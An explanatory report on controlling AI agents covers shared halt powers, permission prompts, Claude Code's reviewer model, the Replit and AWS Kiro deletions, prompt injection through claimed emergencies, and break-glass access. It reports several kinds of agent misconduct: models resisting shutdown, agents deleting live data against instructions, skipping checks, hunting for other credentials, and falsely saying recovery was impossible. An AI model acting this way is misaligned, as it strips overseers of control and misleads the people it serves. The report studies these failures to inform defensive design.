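Nobody has shown that today's language models make choices the way the robot in the game does, so the game is more useful as a guide for designers than as a prediction of how these models will behave. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. For now, it seems wise to keep the off switch out of the model's reach and to treat any willingness to be switched off as an extra protection.

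### Who should hold the channel

Parties can disagree about whether a developer's power over its own model is a safeguard or a threat, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US military. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

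On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

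The government's concern is reasonable, because a military that relies on a model during an operation could lose it at a critical moment if the developer disagrees with the operation or an intruder gains access to the developer's controls. But the developer often knows most about how its model fails, and may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. A customer that removes all the developer's influence may also lose the quickest way to stop a faulty model.

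A developer's "influence" over a model may include the power to retrain it, restrict what it will do, withdraw it from a customer or halt it in an emergency, and a contract could treat these powers separately. Secret changes to a model's behaviour are especially worrying for a military customer. An emergency halt is easier to notice and to limit. The contract could specify which faults justify a halt, require a record of each use and give the customer a say in when the model restarts.

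Several parties could also share the power to halt an AI system. Suppose each party would order a halt in 80% of true emergencies and has a 5% chance per year of ordering one wrongly. If their decisions are independent, the rule for combining them greatly affects both the chance of a halt in a true emergency and the chance of a wrongful one.

| Who can halt the model | True emergencies halted | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year |
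|---|---|---|
| One party | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two | 96% | 10% |
| Two together | 64% | 0.3% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.7% |

Requiring agreement from any two of three parties, perhaps the developer, the customer and an independent inspector, does better on both counts than relying on one. The figures are invented, and real parties would not be fully independent, because they might all rely on the same faulty monitor. Agreement also takes time, so if agents can take thousands of actions in a few minutes, one party could be allowed to halt the model at once, with a second party's agreement needed to keep it halted for more than an hour.

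That compromise would suit a research cluster or an office assistant better than a weapon in use, where even a short halt could lead to deaths. A military customer would need a practised way to carry on without the model, as it would anyway in case the model failed on its own.

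## Permission exceptions for AI agents

OpenAI's Control Room stops an agent that would otherwise continue. People who use agents every day more often want an agent to continue after it has stopped to ask permission.

A language model can't open a file or run a command by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format, and an ordinary program around the model decides whether to carry it out. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that program runs some requests automatically, blocks others and requires the user's approval for the rest.

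A limit on an AI agent holds only if the program running the agent, or the system that receives its command, enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after being told to stop. The instruction was only text for the model to read, and no program enforced it.

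### One task, three exceptions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits two files, and then proposes to delete a database table and rebuild it with the right columns. The developer thinks the table holds test data, but a customer-facing service also depends on it.

The developer may approve this one deletion when the program displays the command and waits for an answer. This exception is narrow, but the prompt usually shows the command and not its effects. If the agent has put the deletion inside a script, the developer may see only the script's name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, although approving it authorises any code in that file. Some programs also offer to stop asking about similar commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction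 Problem* (2026) warns that these "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

A developer can switch approval off for a whole session, using an option that Claude Code calls "dangerously-skip-permissions". Someone who turns it on in the morning to avoid questions about small edits has also approved, in advance, any deletion the agent attempts that afternoon.

An AI agent can inherit a developer's privileges because it commonly runs under the developer's login. For example, the developer might still have full rights to the live database that were granted during an outage last year. If the agent issues a command to delete data there, the database accepts it because the credentials are valid, and logs it under the developer's name. If the developer had rights only to a test copy, the command would fail whether or not anyone had approved it.

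| Source of the exception | Who decides | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one action | The user, on seeing the command | That command and any script it runs | When the command finishes |
| Approval switched off | The user, in advance | Every command in the session | When the session ends or the user changes the setting |
| Inherited privileges | Whoever set up the user's account | Everything the account can reach | When someone reduces the account's rights |

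### How closely people check

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with drug alerts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. The rate would rise if models improved or if users became less attentive.

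To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

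The human figure may be too low, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose than most developers, and because Anthropic was about to make the automated check its default. But the fall during long sessions is consistent with habituation. The testers' lack of personal stake explains it less well, because that was the same at the start.

The experiment also shows that a human reviewer would add little to the automated check. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is a small gain for the work of having a person approve everything the software has already passed.

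Routine approval is also common in independent surveys. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can't make up for this, since a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

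Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions, so most could not easily have checked those actions afterwards either.

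Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported, so the careless share is probably higher.

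People can switch off approval and still supervise an agent carefully. Records from millions of Claude Code sessions, cited by Wu and colleagues, show that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in may be safer than someone who approves every prompt without reading it. However, this works only if the harmful action is slow enough to interrupt.

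### Rules that send the question back

Users could set an agent's permissions in advance, while they have time to think, instead of during the work. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another group set standing rules for four categories (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information) by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

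The people with standing rules blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, about 40% compared with 60% in the group that approved everything individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

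Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Permanently deleting an old timesheet is more worrying, and more than a third of those who reviewed each action individually allowed it. A "never" rule would have blocked this deletion, but also deletions the task required, which may be why so few people chose it.

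### Software that approves software

Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Actions such as reading files and editing the current project skip this review because they either change nothing or are easy to reverse. For other actions, including most shell commands, the second model judges both what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.

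The review has two stages. The first is a fast filter that makes a yes-or-no decision and is deliberately set to block too much. If it blocks an action, the model reviews that action again with more reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process 0.4%. However, the second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

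If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions auto mode would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. A person who received five false alarms for every real one might start to ignore them all. Auto mode avoids this by returning each refusal to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The program involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

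Anthropic found that in most of the cases it examined where a reviewing model missed a dangerous action, the model had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People make similar mistakes when they treat a supervisor's general approval as permission for a particular bypass.

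Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A hospital lacks this protection if it judges an override only by the reason the user typed.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Whether this makes a user safer depends on what they did before. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with approvals bypassed, and for those users even a check that misses 17% is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

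A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, which limits the damage it can do with no need to review each action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reports that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But somebody has to configure the sandbox correctly, and tasks that need the network or other systems require openings in it.

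### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database despite a "code and action freeze", Tom's Hardware reports.

The agent's permission to change live data was too broad for development work. SaaStr explains that development and live use shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on that database. No review step checked the commands before they reached the live data. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change the code, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but like the safety researcher's instruction to confirm before acting, these warnings didn't stop the agent.

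The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, the loss might have been permanent. The person in charge should therefore test recovery independently of the agent that caused the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better restoration and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now gives each published application its own production database, so changes during development don't directly alter live data. This separation is a much stronger remedy than a more emphatic instruction because it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

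### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites the newspaper as reporting that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

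Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

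Although the two accounts conflict, they agree that the role was too broad and that changes to a production system lacked a second person's approval, which Amazon made mandatory afterwards. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon also hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched the prompts off, so we can't tell which of those exceptions combined with the inherited privileges.

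Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. But companies often give experienced engineers more access than any one job needs, trusting them not to use most of it. An agent inherits that access without having earned the trust. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It would need to publish error rates for similar changes made by agents and by people to settle whether they are.

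The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal document about later outages had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintained that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

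### Claimed emergencies

An emergency override gives people a reason to claim there is an emergency. An attacker who wants an agent to skip a check can write that the payment system is down, that the head of engineering has approved the change and that there is no time to confirm. Rather than send this message to the agent directly, the attacker may instead put it in a web page, an email or a bug report that the agent reads during its work, a technique called prompt injection.

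An agent can also treat an ordinary obstacle as a reason for an exception when no attacker is involved. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent's software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent met a login error and searched the computer for other credentials. Nobody had claimed an emergency in either case, but both agents treated finishing the task as enough reason to bypass a control.

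Developers try to train models to resist such claims. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Claude should view "appeals to special authority or urgency with appropriate skepticism", and often treat them as a reason to report a concern. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gives "no authority by default" to instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs, such as an email marked urgent that the agent has opened.

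This training seems to have some effect. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. With approvals bypassed, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep changing the message until one works.

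Scepticism can also lead an agent to reject a real emergency message, which, like a fake one, may be abrupt, poorly explained and sent from an unusual account. The agent can't tell from the wording whether the emergency is real. It needs evidence that the sender can't forge, such as an incident that the on-call engineer has declared in a separate system. This evidence is worth little if the agent can write to that system.

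### Should an agent hold break-glass access?

The main argument for giving an agent emergency access is speed. During Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, engineers reversed the faulty change 21 minutes after declaring an incident. An agent already monitoring the network might have reversed it in one or two minutes. It would also be available at night, when the one engineer with the right access might be asleep.

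Most developers seem to oppose giving agents broad access, at least in surveys. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 56.1% said they would never give an agent root access, which is full control of a computer. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that an agent shouldn't have that much access without peer review.

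Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Running the command personally is better, because someone who switches to a mode without checks for one command may forget to switch back.

The value of speed depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 a minute and a person would take 15 minutes to respond, so that an immediate and correct repair saves $150,000. If p is the chance that the agent's repair is wrong and C is the damage a wrong repair does, letting the agent act is worthwhile when

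(1 − p) × $150,000 > p × C

| Emergency action | Damage if wrong (C) | Worthwhile if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the latest change | $20,000 | 88% |
| Restarting a service that customers are using | $150,000 | 50% |
| Deleting and rebuilding a database | $5,000,000 | 3% |

These figures are invented and don't account for hostile use. Emergency credentials for people can stay in a safe, but if an agent can use emergency credentials at will, so can anyone who hijacks it.

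A company could get much of the speed of an emergency account with less risk by giving the agent a short list of emergency actions instead. A separate program would hold the credentials and carry out only those actions, such as reversing the latest change, and only while an incident was open. It would record each action under the agent's name and alert the on-call engineer. A person would still have to approve anything irreversible, and should see both the command and what it would destroy. That person would also need an emergency account that works without the agent, since the outage might have disabled the agent too.
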